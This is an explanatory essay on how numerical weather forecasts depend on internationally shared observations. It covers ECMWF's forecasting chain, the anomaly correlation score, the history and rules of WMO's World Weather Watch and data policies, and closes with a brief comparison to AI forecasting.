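# Shared data and pooled institutions in weather forecasting, and whether AI forecasting has an equivalent

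## How weather forecasts depend on measurements from other countries

Weather forecasts for more than a day or so ahead depend on measurements from many countries. Almost every country measures the atmosphere over its own territory and shares the results, and a few centres use the pooled measurements to forecast weather for the whole globe. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, coordinates the sharing through its World Weather Watch programme. One of the forecasting centres, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in Reading, England, belongs to a group of European states that decided in the 1970s to pool their scientific and technical resources. Forecasts have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the shared data and pooled institutions. A related question is whether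 people who try to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have anything similar, or could have.

The forecasts discussed here come from numerical weather prediction, in which a computer uses physical equations to calculate the future state of the atmosphere from its present state. The calculation needs the present state over the whole planet, which no country can measure by itself.

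### One five-day forecast, from instrument to check

A forecast that ECMWF starts from midnight on a Monday for the weather over Germany that Saturday begins with observations, which are single measurements of the atmosphere, ocean or land surface, each with its time, place and instrument. Some come from weather stations, ships, buoys and aircraft. Others come from radiosondes, instruments carried up by balloons that measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as they rise. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments. Satellites detect radiation rather than measuring air temperature directly, and scientists infer temperature and humidity from the wavelengths that different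 gases absorb and emit. These inferences can be biased, so forecasting centres use the much smaller number of direct measurements to calibrate the satellites.

The reports have to reach the centre within hours. National weather services send theirs over the Global Telecommunication System. *Pioneering the Collection and Exchange of Meteorological Data* (Branski, 2010) describes this as a three-level network in which national links feed regional hubs and a main network joins the hubs around the clock. Space agencies have fast dedicated lines. Each forecast run has a cut-off time, and it can't use reports that arrive later. In its June 2019 system upgrade, ECMWF moved the cut-off later and widened the span of observations for its early run from six hours to eight.

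Even 60 million observations leave gaps, and some observations contradict each other. Data assimilation deals with both problems by combining the new observations with a short earlier forecast to produce the analysis, a gridded estimate of the atmosphere's present state. *50 years of ECMWF* (ECMWF, 2025) describes the method ECMWF introduced in 1997. The system compares a short forecast from the previous analysis with all the observations from a 12-hour window. It then adjusts the estimated state at the start of the window to minimize a penalty that grows with the distance from the forecast and from the observations.

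Suppose the earlier forecast gives a temperature of 10 °C at some place, with a typical error of 1 degree, and an instrument there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. The penalty for an estimate x is (x − 10)²/1² + (x − 12)²/2², which is smallest at x = 10.4. The analysis moves a fifth of the way from the forecast towards the observation, because the forecast is more reliable. The real calculation does this for millions of values at once. The equations of the atmosphere link these values, so a pressure report from one ship also changes the estimated wind nearby. The earlier forecast also contains information from previous days' measurements.

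A centre can use the same procedure to produce a reanalysis, a long and consistent record of past weather, by running decades of old observations through one fixed modern system. ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, goes back to January 1940.

The model starts from Monday's analysis and calculates the weather forward to Saturday. ECMWF's physics-based model has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels. The centre runs it 51 times, with one control forecast and 50 others that include small changes to represent uncertainty in the starting state and the model. The spread of this ensemble indicates how much a small uncertainty about Monday's weather could affect the forecast for the weekend. The runs continue to day 15, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble forecasts*. On Saturday, the centre compares the forecast with a new analysis for that day.

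### Why a forecast for Europe needs data from the Pacific

At Europe's latitude, the winds several kilometres up blow mostly from west to east, and weather systems travel with them. Forecast errors also spread eastward, passing from one system to the next faster than the systems themselves move. If Monday's analysis misplaces a trough of low pressure over the Pacific, the forecast soon puts the next ridge to the east in the wrong place, then the trough beyond that.

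If the effect of an error travels 2,000 km a day, an ordinary speed for this kind of disturbance, it covers 10,000 km in five days, or roughly 140 degrees of longitude at 50° north. An error that affects the forecast for Germany five days ahead would therefore have started over the Pacific, just off the coast of Canada. By the fifth day, the weather that German stations measured on the first day has moved east. According to Modigliani and colleagues, local observations help a great deal with forecasts for the next few hours, while forecasts several days ahead depend on a global picture that includes oceans, deserts and polar regions.

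Errors also grow as they travel. In *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001) measured how fast pairs of ECMWF forecasts for the same moment diverged when they started a day apart. If errors double every two days, to take a round figure, they are more than five times as large by day five. The growth eventually stops, and in a set of 21-day forecasts the errors levelled out near the end, close to the limit set by the atmosphere's natural variability.

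This is why the starting point is worth so much effort. If errors double every two days, a centre that cuts its starting error by 30% can forecast about one day further ahead with the same accuracy. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that real errors grow in a more complicated way, but a smaller starting error still extends the forecast.

### How meteorologists score the result

The standard score uses the height of the 500 hectopascal (hPa) pressure surface, where air pressure is just under half its sea-level average of about 1,013 hPa. This surface is around 5.5 km up, lower in cold troughs and higher in warm ridges, and the winds at that level steer storms. A map of its height therefore shows the large-scale weather without the local detail of hills and showers.

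Correlating the forecast map directly with the real one would flatter the forecast, as ECMWF (2015) warned in an earlier edition of its user guide, because the ordinary seasonal pattern appears in both. Meteorologists therefore subtract the climatology, the average for that place and time of year, from each map and correlate what remains, the anomalies. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a public test for comparing weather models, gives the formula for the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), which for a single forecast is

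ACC = Σ w f′ o′ / √( Σ w f′² × Σ w o′² )

Here f′ is the forecast anomaly at a grid point, o′ is the anomaly in the analysis at the same time, w weights the point by the area it represents, and the sums run over all grid points. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exact opposites. Meteorologists usually quote the score as a percentage.

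An invented example with three places of equal weight shows how it behaves. Heights are in metres, with anomalies in brackets.

| Place | Normal height | What happened | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5,520 | 5,600 (+80) | 5,560 (+40) | 5,600 (+80) |
| Germany | 5,500 | 5,540 (+40) | 5,580 (+80) | 5,580 (+80) |
| Ukraine | 5,480 | 5,400 (−80) | 5,400 (−80) | 5,520 (+40) |

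The squared anomalies in each column add up to 14,400, so the denominator is 14,400 for both forecasts. The numerator for forecast A is 40×80 + 80×40 + 80×80 = 12,800, which gives a score of 0.89. For forecast B it is 80×80 + 80×40 − 40×80 = 6,400, which gives a score of 0.44. Forecast B was exactly right about Ireland but predicted a ridge over Ukraine, where a trough arrived.

By convention, a forecast stops being useful when its ACC falls below 60%. Below that level, according to ECMWF's current user guide, the forecast positions of weather systems no longer have value. This threshold comes from experience, but the 50% level can be derived. If forecast and real anomalies have the same typical size A, the forecast's mean squared error is 2A²(1 − ACC). Predicting the climatological average every day gives a mean squared error of A², and the two are equal when the ACC is 0.5. Forecast B does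 worse than the climatological average, with squared errors that sum to 16,000 compared with 14,400.

Sources agree less about what counts as good. *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) treats anything above 80% as highly accurate, while ECMWF's 2015 guide describes only "some skill in large-scale synoptic patterns" at about that level.

The score has two weaknesses. It depends on the weather, tending to rise in a season of strong, persistent anomalies and fall in a season close to normal. Also, each centre usually scores its forecasts against its own analysis, which its own model helped to produce. Radiosondes offer a more independent check. For the northern hemisphere, Simmons and Hollingsworth found that ECMWF's errors in the 500 hPa height were much the same against radiosondes as against analyses. For the southern hemisphere, five-day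 forecasts from the Met Office, the British weather service, had errors of 72 m against analyses but 53 to 57 m against radiosondes. The lower figure is partly due to location, since most of the southern radiosondes fly well away from the stormy Southern Ocean.

### A day per decade

Meteorologists often say that forecasts gain one day per decade, meaning that the range at which they reach a fixed level of accuracy lengthens by a day every ten years. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that four-day and five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere in 2001 were about as accurate as three-day and four-day forecasts in 1990. *Progress and Prospects in Weather and Climate Modelling* (2020) reports that seven-day forecasts are as accurate as five-day forecasts were twenty years earlier. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that one-week forecasts are as accurate as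 three-day forecasts were in 1980. These last two are hardly independent confirmations, because both rely on ECMWF's own curves. A Met Office figure, cited in Ritchie's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (Our World in Data, 2024), comes from a different centre and gives the same rate, with four-day forecasts now as accurate as one-day forecasts were 30 years ago.

ECMWF's annual check of its own performance, by Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, brings the record up to 2025.

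| Period | 500 hPa height forecasts from ECMWF | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Three-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere score only a little above five-day forecasts for the northern | Simmons and Hollingsworth |
| 1998–2001 | The southern hemisphere gains a full day in three years and almost catches up | Simmons and Hollingsworth |
| Early 2000s | Five-day forecasts count as highly accurate | Ritchie |
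| 2024 | Three-day forecasts score around 97%; seven-day forecasts approach the "highly accurate" level | Ritchie |
| Mid-2020s | The control forecast typically drops to 60% around day 8 or 9, the ensemble average around day 10 | ECMWF |
| 2025 | The range at which the score drops to 80% shows no clear new gain; six-day errors are the lowest so far | Haiden and colleagues |

Haiden and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain in the last row partly to year-to-year swings in the weather, which mask a trend, and partly to single forecasts having improved less than ensembles. Six-day error fell to a record low. Slightly more persistent weather probably made forecasting easier in the southern hemisphere, but errors also fell in the northern hemisphere, where the weather had become less persistent. Ensemble scores show a clearer advance. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance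 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved these scores at upper levels more than any other single upgrade since 2011. A gain of a day per decade is a fair description of this score over four decades, but it doesn't reliably indicate the change in any particular year.

### Measurement, exchange and processing

Saturday's forecast for Germany depended on three things. Somebody had to measure the atmosphere on a schedule and in comparable units, including in places where few people live. The measurements had to reach other countries in a common format before the cut-off. And a centre with the right method, staff and computers had to turn them into an analysis and a forecast, then check the result. WMO divided the World Weather Watch the same way in 1963, into three global systems for observing, telecommunication and data processing.

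Good measurement, sharing and processing don't always occur together. A country can measure well and keep the results to itself. Data can also be shared with people who lack the computing power to use them. The computer on which ECMWF developed its first model, for example, needed 12 days to produce a ten-day forecast. A rich country depends on others more for measurements than for processing, because it cannot launch radiosondes from everyone else's territory but can process the data itself if it is willing to pay. The Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction both run their own global forecasts, although Stephen English, ECMWF's deputy director of research, describes ECMWF's output as something "no single national meteorological service could easily produce alone".

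"AI forecasting" can mean two things. One is forecasting with a machine-learned weather model, which learns to predict the weather from past analyses instead of solving physical equations. ECMWF has run one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, since February 2025, and Haiden and Chevallier put its errors several days ahead at typically 5–15% below those of the physics-based model. It still needs the whole chain of shared measurements. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it learned from the ERA5 reanalysis and starts from observations that the physics-based system has already incorporated. The other meaning is AI-progress forecasting, which predicts what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Its forecasters rely largely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Much of what they want to know is internal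 to the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside these companies, organizations that track trends, such as Epoch AI and METR, regularly publish measurements of AI.

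## How the World Weather Watch was agreed and how it works

National weather services were exchanging measurements long before WMO's members approved the World Weather Watch in 1963. But their networks did not cover most of the southern hemisphere, and no service could make another follow a common standard.

### Voluntary exchange, 1780 to 1957

In 1780 a learned society in Mannheim, the Societas Meteorologica Palatina, began organizing weather stations across Europe. According to Rasmussen's *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, about 40 stations used comparable instruments and posted their records to Mannheim once a year. A siege of the city ended the work in 1795. The records arrived too late to be used for forecasting, but in 1820 they were used for the first systematic attempt at weather maps.

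The telegraph let people learn of weather before it reached them. In the United States, Joseph Henry of the Smithsonian Institution gave instruments to telegraph companies in return for daily readings, and had more than 100 stations by 1860. Ships had no telegraph, but they kept logs. In August 1853, delegates from 12 countries met in Brussels and adopted a proposal by Matthew Fontaine Maury, a US Navy lieutenant. Under it, all maritime nations would observe the same things with the same methods and enter them in a uniform log, so that anyone could compare readings from different ships.

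Twenty years later, a congress in Vienna extended the idea to stations on land and founded the International Meteorological Organization. Its members were weather services, which were free to ignore its standards. Edwards (2006), in *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism*, describes how little it could do. It had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and its budget never exceeded $20,000 a year. Its first global network, the Réseau Mondial, grew out of a 1905 proposal and collected only monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and precipitation from about 500 land stations. Most of the data came by post. The 1911 data were published in 1917, some later volumes were up to thirteen years late, and the last volume covered 1932.

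Many of the directors preferred a weak organization because they feared that politicians would take over a stronger one. By the 1930s this view was losing support. Governments had set up a separate commission for air navigation with its own officially recognized weather standards. New theories of how polar and warmer air interact had also made reports from the whole hemisphere useful to forecasters. By the end of that decade, teletype and shortwave radio carried a rudimentary real-time exchange of weather data across the northern hemisphere between the tropics and the Arctic Circle, in a confusing number of codes.

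After the war, 31 governments signed the convention that created WMO, and the convention came into force in 1950. WMO had the backing of governments and the UN, but still could not compel its members to act. They had to "do their utmost" to carry out its decisions, but could opt out by notifying the secretary-general and giving reasons. The Soviet Union, for example, went on observing every two hours when most members thought every three was enough. In 1955 WMO's congress, the meeting of all its members, divided practices into those needed for a minimal global data set, which it expected everyone to follow, and those it only recommended.

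The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 tested this loose arrangement. About 2,100 surface stations and 650 upper-air stations reported for its weather programme, including three chains running from pole to pole. Compiling the full set of data, on 16,500 miniature photographic cards, took until 1961, which was acceptable for research but too late for forecasting. In 1959 some delegates proposed that WMO should keep collecting data centrally, but the majority left the job to the national services.

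### Satellites, the UN and the plan of 1967

By then computer forecasting was making a better network more useful, and satellites were making one more feasible. At the end of the 1950s, ten countries were running computer forecasts or planning to, and gaps in the data harmed these forecasts much more than they had harmed forecasts made from hand-drawn maps. Satellites could fill some of the gaps. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957, and the United States launched TIROS-1, the first dedicated weather satellite, on 1 April 1960. WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50* (2013) describes the early launches as "key triggers" for the programme.

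President John F. Kennedy provided the political opening in his *Address to the UN General Assembly* on 25 September 1961. The speech was mostly about disarmament, but in one sentence he promised new proposals for all countries to work together on predicting the weather and, in time, controlling it. American scientists had already been working on the idea. Rasmussen traces the name "World Weather Watch" to a planning report from the US National Academy of Sciences and writes that this planning contributed to the speech, while WMO credits the name to the American meteorologist Harry Wexler.

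Three months later the UN acted on it. The General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), usually cited as Resolution 1721, asked WMO to study how to advance atmospheric science and improve forecasting "in the light of developments in outer space", and to report by the following summer. WMO's secretary-general gave the task to Wexler and to Viktor Bugaev, a Soviet meteorologist, who worked together in Geneva in early 1962.

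Wexler and Bugaev had about six months to write their report, which WMO's executive committee approved in June 1962. They outlined a system that would let each weather service do its job "without each service having to perform all the steps". World and regional centres would turn the pooled observations into analyses and forecasts, and send each national service what it needed. Bugaev said the aim was to ensure that any country could receive weather information on any scale. Wexler and Bugaev also called for many more observations on the ground, a coordinated telecommunication system, and training and technical help for poorer countries.

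When a UN committee discussed the report that December, WMO's representative, Langlo, addressed the objection that most countries could leave satellites to the great powers. He said that satellite pictures were hard to use fully without some direct readings from the surface and lower atmosphere (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1291st Meeting*, 1962). There were almost no such readings over large parts of the tropics and the southern oceans, so the space powers needed other countries' stations to get the full value from their own satellites.

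The next step was Resolution 1802, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the First Committee* (1962). It asked WMO for a more detailed plan and invited the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, to develop a research programme alongside it. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the sponsors of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1962). The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 14 December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

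WMO's congress approved the concept of the World Weather Watch in April 1963, along with a planning unit and a development fund. Working out the details took four more years, and WMO issued more than 25 planning reports in 1967 alone. The 1967 congress adopted the first full plan, for 1968 to 1971. Under the plan, members would use the system only for peaceful purposes, build on existing facilities as far as possible, and receive both observations and processed forecasts.

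### Three systems, each on three levels

The programme had three systems: the Global Observing System, the Global Telecommunication System and the Global Data-Processing System, which WMO later renamed the Global Data-processing and Forecasting System. The plan gave each system a world, a regional and a national level.

| | World | Regional | National |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Satellites that a few members run and many use | Basic networks of stations that the countries of a region agree on | Each country's own stations, balloons and radars |
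| Telecommunication | A main trunk circuit between the world centres and the regional hubs | Lines between the hubs and national centres | Lines between stations and the national centre |
| Data processing | Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, for large-scale analyses and forecasts | Centres that add detail for their part of the world, 25 of them in the early 1980s | Forecasts and warnings for the country's own public |

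The levels let a country with no supercomputer use the results from one. A world centre calculates the large-scale pattern, a regional centre adds detail, and the national service combines the two with local knowledge. In practice the division has become less clear. Rasmussen counts more than 30 national centres outside the designated regional ones that run some kind of numerical model, a few of them for the whole globe.

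WMO owns almost none of these facilities. *World Weather Watch (WWW)*, WMO's programme page, describes them as "operated by Members", and the members also pay for them. WMO sets the rules for which quantities a station measures and at what hours, how to calibrate instruments, how to code reports, and how soon to send them. Its technical commissions, made up of experts from the national services, negotiate these rules and revise them as equipment changes.

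WMO's annual budget was nearly $4 million in 1968. Sebestyen (1982), in *Meteorological Networks*, put US spending on running its weather satellites alone at about $150 million a year, which is more than ten times WMO's budget even after adjusting for inflation.

Countries that couldn't afford their share got help. Decolonization created some forty new states after 1955, many with few trained meteorologists. Edwards reports that by 1972 WMO and the UN's development programmes had spent about $55 million on assistance, which paid for some 700 expert missions and 1,500 fellowships. The United States gave most of WMO's share of the money, and the Soviet Union typically gave about half as much, nearly all in equipment and services. The donors also gained, because a new station in an area without coverage improved everyone's analysis, and donated instruments were built to WMO standards.

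The network still fell short of the plan. Branski reports that in the mid-1960s about 8,000 land stations and 4,000 ships made standard surface observations, but only about a tenth of the land stations and a few of the ships measured the upper air. By 2010 the network had about 3,000 more land stations. Radiosonde coverage was harder to expand because each flight uses up an instrument and a balloon. Rasmussen writes that the cost made the planned coverage impossible to reach.

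### One balloon report from Budapest to Washington

Sebestyen's description of the network around 1980 lets us follow a single report. For example, the Hungarian weather service might release a radiosonde in Budapest for the midnight observation. Stations all over the world launch at the same standard hours, so the results form a snapshot of the atmosphere. The instrument rises for more than an hour, sending back its readings by radio.

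The station then turns the readings into groups of five figures. In the code of the time, part of the message might have been 50558 21756 26040. The first group puts the 500 hPa surface (50) at a height of 5,580 metres (558, in tens of metres). The second gives a temperature of −21.7 °C and a dew point 6 degrees lower. Its third digit is odd, which marks the temperature as below zero. The third group gives the wind, blowing from 260 degrees, slightly south of west, at 40 knots. A forecaster in Moscow or Nairobi could read this without knowing Hungarian, and a computer could read it directly.

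The national centre in Budapest had to collect reports within 15 minutes of the stations filing them. Its computer stored each one and forwarded it to Prague, the regional hub, over a leased telephone line that carried 1,200 bits, or about 150 characters, a second. From Prague, the main trunk circuit ran through Offenbach, Paris and Bracknell to Washington. Hungarian observations arrived there within an hour. In the other direction, reports from American ships in the Atlantic reached Budapest within 40 minutes.

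At the start of the 1970s, the telegraph line between Budapest and Moscow was busy 23 hours a day, and observations from Ukraine took two or three hours to get through. The computerized replacement was a big improvement, but Cold War export restrictions delayed it. They kept the computer's manufacturer from supplying the switching software, so the weather service's own programmers spent two years writing it.

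The centre in Washington combined the report with thousands of others into an analysis and ran its forecast from that analysis. The results came back over the same network. Hungarian forecasters used output from Washington, Offenbach and Moscow for their short-range forecasts and paid for none of it. Hungary contributed a few balloon flights a day and received forecasts it could not have calculated itself.

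WMO has since changed how reports travel while keeping the same principle. It has been replacing the figure codes with binary formats that hold more detail. Its first WMO Information System, which Branski described in 2010, added a catalogue that people outside the weather services could search. Under the old system, each centre passes a message to the next along agreed routes. Under the successor, WMO Information System 2.0, a national service puts its data on a web server and publishes a short notice, and any centre that has subscribed to such notices downloads the data over the internet. A small service can do this with free software and an ordinary connection. WMO's members began switching over in the mid-2020s, with the old network running in parallel.

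### Why rivals took part

The Cold War restricted the exchange of weather data, although a WMO brochure (2010) states that it was "no impediment" because weather crosses political boundaries. Edwards found that China, which the UN's membership rules had barred from full membership, shared no weather data before 1956. The Soviet Union shared most of its data but hid the locations of some stations near its northern borders. The US Air Force's weather service estimated these locations by testing which positions best fitted several months of weather maps. Even so, routine exchange held up well. The Cuban and US weather services kept trading their usual reports in October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis.

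The simplest explanation for the exchange of weather data is that countries need each other's observations. In an interview for Eos' *WMO Weathered the Cold War, but Can It Survive Capitalism*, Edwards compared the exchange to international post, which serves every country better when letters can cross borders. A country gives up very little by sharing yesterday's temperature, and the forecast it gets in return depends on other countries sharing theirs. This was as true in 1873 as in 1963, so mutual need is a better explanation of why the exchange lasted than of why governments suddenly decided to expand it.

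The United States and the Soviet Union also had military reasons to care about the weather. Jet aircraft needed forecasts of high-altitude winds, and planners of nuclear war wanted to know where fallout would drift. Spy satellites added another reason, since their cameras were useful only under clear skies. In the 1950s the US Air Force ran the largest weather service in the world, with about 11,500 staff. It shared most of its observations but kept a separate network in case war cut off the civilian one.

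Satellites also raised a legal problem. No treaty fixed how high a nation's airspace extended, so a country might have objected to cameras passing overhead. The historian Walter McDougall, whose work Edwards draws on, argued that Kennedy's proposals for peaceful uses of space had the covert purpose of heading off that objection. Countries that benefited daily from weather satellites would be less inclined to challenge spy satellites. Resolution 1721 fits this reading, since it contains both the request for WMO's weather study and a declaration that outer space is free for all states to use. But this doesn't prove the motive, because a government with no spy satellites might have wanted the same principle.

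Edwards writes that the Soviet Union never raised the issue, probably because it wanted its own satellites to pass freely. But Hungary, a Soviet ally, did raise it. At the UN committee meeting where Langlo presented WMO's case, the Hungarian delegate attacked American reconnaissance satellites and called for binding space law. Four days later Hungary co-sponsored the joint draft with the United States, so the dispute over spying evidently did not prevent agreement on weather.

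Prestige was another motive. In *World Weather Watch and the Cold War* (Long, 2010), the historian Angelina Long argues that each superpower wanted to look like an open and inclusive leader in science, and that exchanging satellite data also helped both overcome technical limits in their own systems. She gives much of the credit to the "Cold Line", a link that the two weather services set up between Moscow and the Washington area in the summer of 1964. She calls it the political basis for the World Weather Watch in *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War* (Callahan, 2014), published under her later name. This is hard to accept in full, because WMO's members had approved the concept more than a year before the line opened. The line more plausibly helped during the four years of planning, by showing that the two countries could exchange data directly.

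Given these motives, the agreement looks like a bargain that required little trust between the superpowers. Each kept its own stations, satellites and forecasts, and could see within hours whether the other's reports were still arriving. A false report would also tend to stand out against reports from nearby stations.

### Better forecasts and the experiment of 1979

The resolutions and plans are good evidence of what governments intended and how they divided the work, but it is much harder to tell from this history how far the World Weather Watch improved forecasts. WMO's anniversary account calls the system "crucially important" for the improvement in forecasts, and Rasmussen notes that five-day forecasts had become more accurate than two-day forecasts were in the 1970s. Neither compares the improvement with what would have happened without the programme. Computers and models were improving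 over the same decades, and weather services would presumably have kept up some exchange anyway, as they had in the 1930s.

Satellites were the main reason for the agreement, but Rasmussen writes that, apart from cloud pictures, they were slow to improve numerical analyses. That began to change in the 1990s, when the major centres learned to feed satellite radiation measurements directly into data assimilation. The 1963 agreement may have been necessary for that improvement, but it clearly wasn't sufficient.

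The planners came closest to the coverage they had wanted with the Global Weather Experiment of 1979. The experiment was part of the Global Atmospheric Research Program, which grew out of the UN's request to the scientific unions. A joint committee of twelve scientists, under WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, ran the research program and was also responsible for recommending new techniques to WMO. WMO ran the operational network. A smaller field experiment in the tropical Atlantic in 1974 had studied how tropical weather systems affect the larger circulation.

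For the 1979 experiment, countries added special equipment to the ordinary network, much of it in places where few people live. Five geostationary satellites, which each stay above a fixed point on the equator, tracked clouds to estimate the wind, and four polar-orbiting satellites measured temperature at different heights. High-altitude balloons drifted around the tropics and reported their positions by satellite. Aircraft dropped instruments by parachute, research ships measured tropical winds, and drifting buoys reported from the Southern Ocean, where there had been almost no observations. Scientists studying the monsoons in Asia and West Africa timed their own field programmes to coincide with the experiment.

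The scientists used the stations, codes, communication lines and centres of the World Weather Watch and added what was missing. Reruns of old observations through a modern system show a jump in southern-hemisphere forecast skill in 1979, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of measurements than any of the resolutions. Many of its instruments also stayed in use after it ended. Drifting buoys, a special deployment in 1979, had become a network of about 1,200 by 2010.

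## The rules for free data exchange and who pays

Each WMO member pays for its own instruments and decides how much to spend on them. A country that launches a weather balloon pays the whole cost, while other countries get better forecasts from it for free. For decades, WMO's data rules dealt mainly with sharing what countries had already measured. A global minimum for how much each country must measure came only in the 2020s, along with a fund for countries that can't afford to meet it.

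### Why countries measure too little

A weather observation resembles what economists call a public good. One forecasting centre can use it without leaving less for others, so once somebody has made it, the world gains most if everybody has it. It isn't a pure public good, because a government can keep its data secret or sell them.

In an invented example, a new balloon station costs $300,000 a year to run. The forecasts it improves are worth $100,000 a year to the country that runs it and $20,000 to each of 50 other countries. The total benefit is $1.1 million a year, but the host loses $200,000 and has no reason to build the station. If all 51 countries are in this position and each builds a station, each has a net gain of $800,000 a year, but a country that builds none while the other 50 build gains $1 million.

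Weather services have kept sharing data anyway, partly because they would pay much of the cost of collecting it even if they didn't share it. Airports need wind and pressure readings, and flood forecasters need rainfall readings. Once a reading has been taken, sending it abroad costs almost nothing, and the sender gets a global forecast in return.

Rich countries need data from upwind, so they also have a reason to help other countries collect it. In the example above, 20 of the other countries could each pay the host $10,000. The host would then break even, and each of the 20 would still be $10,000 ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in the 1960s when they gave instruments and training to newly independent states.

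These incentives are weakest in the places with the fewest observations. Reciprocity works only if a country that stops contributing loses something, and many global forecasts go to every WMO member regardless of what it sends. *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (Snell, 2026) describes an ECMWF forecast dataset that is now free to all WMO members. Cutting off a country that sends nothing would give its people worse storm warnings without producing any more observations. Most such countries are poor, and threatening them wouldn't help them buy weather balloons. Over the open ocean, where observations are also scarce, there is no government to bargain with.

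### The dispute over selling data

In the early 1990s, disputes among rich countries over who could make money from the data strained the exchange. US law excludes federal government publications from copyright, and the US weather service gave its data to anyone for no more than the cost of delivery. Private American forecasting companies built their businesses on this data. Several European governments instead told their weather services to earn part of their own budgets, which the services did by selling data and tailored forecasts.

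The two approaches came into conflict because services that followed them exchanged data through the World Weather Watch. A European service sent its observations to Washington free of charge. The US weather service could then pass them to an American company, which could sell forecasts in Europe in competition with the service that had paid for the observations. Some European services wanted to attach conditions to the data they sent abroad, or to send less.

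Both sides had a reasonable economic case. The case for free data was that an extra copy of an observation costs almost nothing, so any higher price keeps out users who would have benefited, and that taxpayers had already paid for the data once. The Europeans replied that somebody has to pay for the stations. If a finance ministry cuts a weather service's grant because it expects income from sales, and competitors then get the same data free, the service may have to close stations, and everyone's forecasts get worse. The disagreement was about whether governments would make up the lost income, which depends more on budget politics than on the cost of copying.

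In June 1995, WMO's congress agreed on a compromise known as Resolution 40. It required members to exchange "essential" data free and without restriction. These included surface reports every six hours from the main regional networks, all available reports from radiosondes, ships and aircraft, and severe weather warnings. Members were also supposed to share "additional" data, such as more frequent reports from denser networks, but they could restrict the re-export of these data for commercial use. A European service could therefore send its midnight and 6 a.m. readings to everyone while limiting what American companies did with the hourly readings in between. Researchers and teachers were to have free access to both kinds of data for non-commercial work.

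The compromise kept the exchange going, but it worked less well over time. In answers to members' questions, WMO (2021) blamed outdated rules for a "gradual erosion of exchange" and noted that members interpreted them in very different ways. Meanwhile, many governments had moved towards the American position and opened all the data they paid for. ECMWF opened its real-time forecasts in 2025.

### Core and recommended data

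In October 2021 the congress replaced Resolution 40 with the Unified Data Policy (WMO, 2021), which keeps two classes of data under new names. Members "shall" provide core data free and without restriction, and they "should" provide recommended data, but may attach conditions to it. The policy covers seven subjects, including oceans, ice and space weather. The old rules dealt with weather, water and climate in three separate resolutions, and only the weather resolution made any exchange compulsory.

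| Subject | Core data | Recommended data |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Reports from a basic global network of stations; satellite data that the operators have agreed to share; global forecasts from designated centres | Reports from the regional networks |
| Climate | Records from two global networks of surface and upper-air stations | Other climate data listed in WMO's manuals |
| Rivers and lakes | Reports from reference stations | Reports from the other stations that national services need for routine work |
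| Oceans | Marine weather reports and physical measurements from the Global Ocean Observing System | Acidity, chlorophyll and suspended particles |

The 2021 policy also tightened the meaning of "free and unrestricted". Resolution 40 defined the phrase as non-discriminatory and without charge, which arguably left room for conditions as long as they applied to everyone. Under the new definition, anyone may use, reuse and pass on core data without charge or conditions. A provider may still recover the cost of copying and delivery, and may ask to be credited as the source.

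The policy does little to enforce the word "shall", although it is a strong word in WMO's rules. Before the vote, WMO told members that the policy would not in principle create new obligations by itself. The specific duties are in WMO's technical regulations, which the congress can amend without reopening the policy. Members have no deadline for changing their national laws. The policy also recognizes that governments that have "done their utmost" have the right to choose how, and how far, they make data available. The same sentence includes the warning that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained".

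The policy requires WMO to monitor and report on compliance but sets no penalty. If a member falls short, the gap appears in WMO's public monitoring system. A poor country may also miss out on payments from the fund described below, but a rich one risks little beyond its reputation. Russia reduced its balloon launches in 2015, as did the United States in 2025, and both kept receiving other countries' data.

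### A minimum network for the whole globe

At the same session, the congress approved the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), which sets out how much each country must measure. Previously, the countries in each region agreed on their own networks. GBON applies one standard everywhere, based on what global forecasting models need. It has been binding on all members since 2023, according to *Innovating ways to support developing countries* (Repnik, 2026).

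EUCOS, an observing programme of the European weather services, reproduces the rule for stations on land. Members must operate surface stations no more than 200 km apart and should aim for 100 km. Each station must make hourly reports of pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where it applies, snow depth. For the upper air, the rule is a balloon station at least every 500 km, with two launches a day that reach the 30 hPa level, about 24 km up.

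A spacing of 200 km means one station for every 40,000 km², and 500 km means one for every 250,000 km². Tanzania, with an area of about 945,000 km², therefore needs roughly 24 surface stations and four balloon stations. Germany needs nine surface stations and one or two balloon stations, and has many times that number of surface stations. Rich countries can meet the standard easily. It is harder for a poor country, which has to buy the stations and then keep each one reporting every hour of the year in a format that foreign computers can read.

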